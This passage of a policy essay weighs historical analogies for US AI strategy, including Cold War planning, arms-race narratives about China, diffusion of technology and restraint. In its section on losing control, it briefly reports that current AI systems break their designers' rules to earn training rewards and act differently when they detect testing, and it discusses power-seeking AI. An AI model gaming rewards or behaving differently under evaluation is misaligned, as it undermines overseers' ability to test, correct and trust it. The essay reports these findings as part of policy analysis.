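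Military adoption of AI moves more slowly. The American armed forces can take more than a year to certify a model, according to The Cipher Brief, so officials have longer to think about military use than about criminals misusing a model on the day it is released. The fastest precedents also remain relevant despite AI's speed. Solarium's teams needed six weeks, and the direct link between Washington and Moscow came within a year of the Cuban crisis. AI's speed strengthens the case for preparing plans early, as happened with new codes, which were in development years before anyone knew that AI would make them urgent.

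### A system that its makers cannot control

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence. Two are familiar from earlier arms races. A country could lose to its rival, or the race could start a war. The third, which they consider new, is that people could lose control of the technology altogether. Current systems already break their designers' rules to earn rewards in training, and some behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

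Nuclear history has nothing quite like an AI system that might pursue its own aims against its owner's wishes. A Soviet system known as the "dead hand" automated part of the decision to launch, and officials on both sides feared that a bomb might go off by accident or without authorization, but the weapons had no aims of their own in either case.

The possibility of losing control undermines strategies that aim to build superintelligence first, because a country gains nothing from arriving early if it can't control what it builds. Leopold Aschenbrenner answers that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that its government would have to want to, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They also quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall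 the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might similarly accept a high risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

The case for borrowed restraint is stronger, because both governments would share the danger. The nearest precedent is the help that American experts gave their Soviet counterparts with locks for nuclear weapons. A study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, included in Hatz's review, compares cases of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The more complex the technology, the more the two sides had to work together and trust each other, because each risked exposing secrets. A general method for testing whether an AI model is deceiving its users might be easy to share, but helping a rival apply it to the rival's best model would reveal a good deal about that model.

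Some experts think that loss of control is unlikely, and Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review which found it hard to be very confident either that the danger is large or that it does not exist. Even if the question stays open, a strategy copied from 1950 has a problem, because NSC-68 made no provision for a danger that came from America's own weapons programme.

### Choosing a case to fit the conclusion

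Critics of historical analogy complain that people decide what they want and then look for a case to support it. Transformer cites a 2017 example in which Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. People can also use the same case to support opposite positions. Kissinger and Allison cite the Baruch Plan to dismiss proposals for global control of AI, while others in Hatz's review cite it to argue that such proposals deserve a hearing.

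A comparison can be sound even when someone chose it to serve a purpose. Lawyers pick precedents that help their clients, and courts still learn from the argument because the other side can answer. Khong's finding that Johnson's advisers used the same analogies in private also suggests that people often believe the comparisons they make. A better test is whether the person citing a case reports the parts that count against their conclusion. SCSP does badly on this test because it borrowed NSC-68's headings without mentioning the hydrogen bomb decision that led to the review. Aschenbrenner does better because he volunteers that Congress and the vice-president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project.

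There are few historical cases to study. Hatz notes that scholars of the early nuclear age have only one example and can't rerun it to see what else might have happened.

### Can talk of a race start one?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) made an early distinction between the dangers of an AI race and the dangers of describing AI development as a race. An actual race might tempt developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. In a 2026 chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

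According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for using AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. In its latest five-year plan, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has made no concerted effort to pool computing power under state control, which a serious state project would need to do. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

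Arbel and Tokson explain how a false story about an AI race could become true. American leaders announce a race and invest accordingly. Chinese leaders read this as hostile intent and invest more, and Americans then cite the Chinese spending as proof that they were right. Something like the first half may already have happened, if Elsa Kania is right that the Obama administration's AI reports helped prompt China's 2017 plan. In 2025 a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference said that the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made life harder for people in China who wanted safety rules.

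Race language also serves domestic interests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies invoke national security to argue against rules for AI. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, reports similar complaints that this narrative exaggerates China's abilities and promotes commercial interests.

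Defenders of the race story can reply that the competition is real whatever people call it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Chinese models trail the leading American ones by months. Published plans are also poor evidence about secret ones, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public". The case against the race story also rests on fewer independent sources than it seems to. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a paper on the subject with the Transformer article's author, and Rendall and colleagues cite both that paper and his chapter.

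The critics are right to doubt the strongest version of the story, in which Beijing has committed everything to reaching superintelligence first, because nobody has produced good evidence for it. They have not shown that American policy could safely ignore China, and most do not claim that it could. The Federation of American Scientists panel took a sensible middle position, that American strategy must take account of China but should not treat the rivalry as a simple race between two similar competitors.

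This criticism applies mainly to borrowing a sense of alarm from the precedents. A president can set up rival teams or propose a telephone link without telling anyone that a race is under way.

### Electricity instead of the bomb

Other critics accept that history is a guide but think analysts have chosen the wrong precedents. Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest case in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which compares three industrial revolutions. He argues that the advantage went to countries that spread a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, which took decades and depended on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. Many accounts of rising powers instead stress dominance of an important new industry. Germany was strong in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by spreading skill in making and using machines. In the 1980s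 Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States gained more from computers.

On this view, US officials in 1983 worried about the wrong thing. Even if Japan's project had produced a brilliant machine, it would have mattered less than how many American businesses learned to use computers. Chessen and Martell's programme of AI training and advice for small firms follows similar reasoning.

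The Cipher Brief applies the argument to China. It estimates that the American lead in frontier models is only two or three months and argues that China may be ahead in putting AI to work. Alibaba's Qwen models have had more than 700 million downloads, and developers have built over 180,000 other models from them. China also installs 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots. Downloads are a weak measure of economic benefit, because many people try a model once, but the robot installations suggest that China's economy is good at adopting machines.

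The main reply is that AI may not behave like electricity. A RAND report on early leads in AGI describes two possibilities. Rivals may invest and imitate until the leader's advantage wears away, as they did with earlier technologies, or AGI may differ from those technologies in ways that let the leader stay ahead. The obvious candidate for such a difference is self-improvement, since AI, unlike an electric motor, can help design its successors and already does a growing share of AI research.

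A strategy of diffusion also doesn't fully address dangerous capabilities. Spreading the technology as widely as possible makes sense for accounting software but not for a model that can break into hospital computer systems. Ding's history is therefore most useful for economic policy, where NSC-68 and the Manhattan Project are least useful. A government will need a different approach for the few abilities it wants to keep from spreading.

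### Restraint and the last war

Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, writing for CSIS, reject the Cold War model of strategy and recommend restraint, a tradition they associate with the nineteenth century and George Washington's Farewell Address. They argue that Russia's relative decline and American nuclear deterrence leave the United States secure, so a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it grew large enough to threaten the American homeland. They do not consider China's pursuit of AI dominance an existential threat.

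Their programme is mainly economic. The United States would invest at home in data, computing power and energy, and avoid distant military commitments. It would trade for what it can't make, since China supplies 98 per cent of the world's gallium and processes 90 per cent of its rare earths, and Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and some European countries have chipmaking skills that are hard to move. Looser partnerships among governments, companies and state investment funds would take over part of the role of military alliances. Drones could replace some soldiers, which would save money.

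This corrects NSC-68's assumption that every loss anywhere is a step towards defeat. It deals less well with dangers that have nothing to do with China's relative power. Lonergan and Jensen apply restraint to armies abroad much more than to technology at home, where they want lighter regulation so that American AI companies can grow. But a badly controlled American system would threaten the homeland however friendly relations with Beijing were. They mention Stuart Russell's and Nick Bostrom's warnings about this but don't make them part of their strategy.

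Even critics of one precedent usually recommend another. The Cipher Brief accuses Washington of fighting the last war and says officials have overlooked the workers whom AI may displace. Yet it proposes Cold War-style arms control and a new version of the GI Bill, which helped Second World War veterans with education and housing.

### Why analogies are likely to stay

Defenders of historical comparison argue that officials who face something new will think of something old, so it is better for them to say which case they have in mind. The Institute for Law & AI survey lists many ways analogies mislead but accepts that they may be hard to avoid. Hatz thinks it is essential to keep studying the nuclear comparison because policymakers already use it.

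A precedent can also suggest how much governments will need to change, even when it is a poor guide to which measures they should adopt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes how governments responded to the atomic bomb by greatly increasing science funding, building a system of treaties, centring defence on deterrence, and planning bunkers and missile defences. The paper predicts that AI will require adaptation on a similar scale. This doesn't imply that governments should adopt AI versions of those measures, and it gives them little help in choosing what to do first.

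The defenders' strongest point is that other people can check an explicit analogy. The White House wrote that America must win the AI race as it won the space race, so Arbel and Tokson could ask what would count as landing on the Moon. An official who thought of AI as another Sputnik but never said so would have been much harder to correct. Neustadt and May's method of listing likenesses and differences also requires the analogy to be stated. But checking an analogy helps only if policymakers take the result seriously. In 1964 George Ball set out in writing how Vietnam differed from Korea, but Johnson's advisers kept using the Korean analogy.
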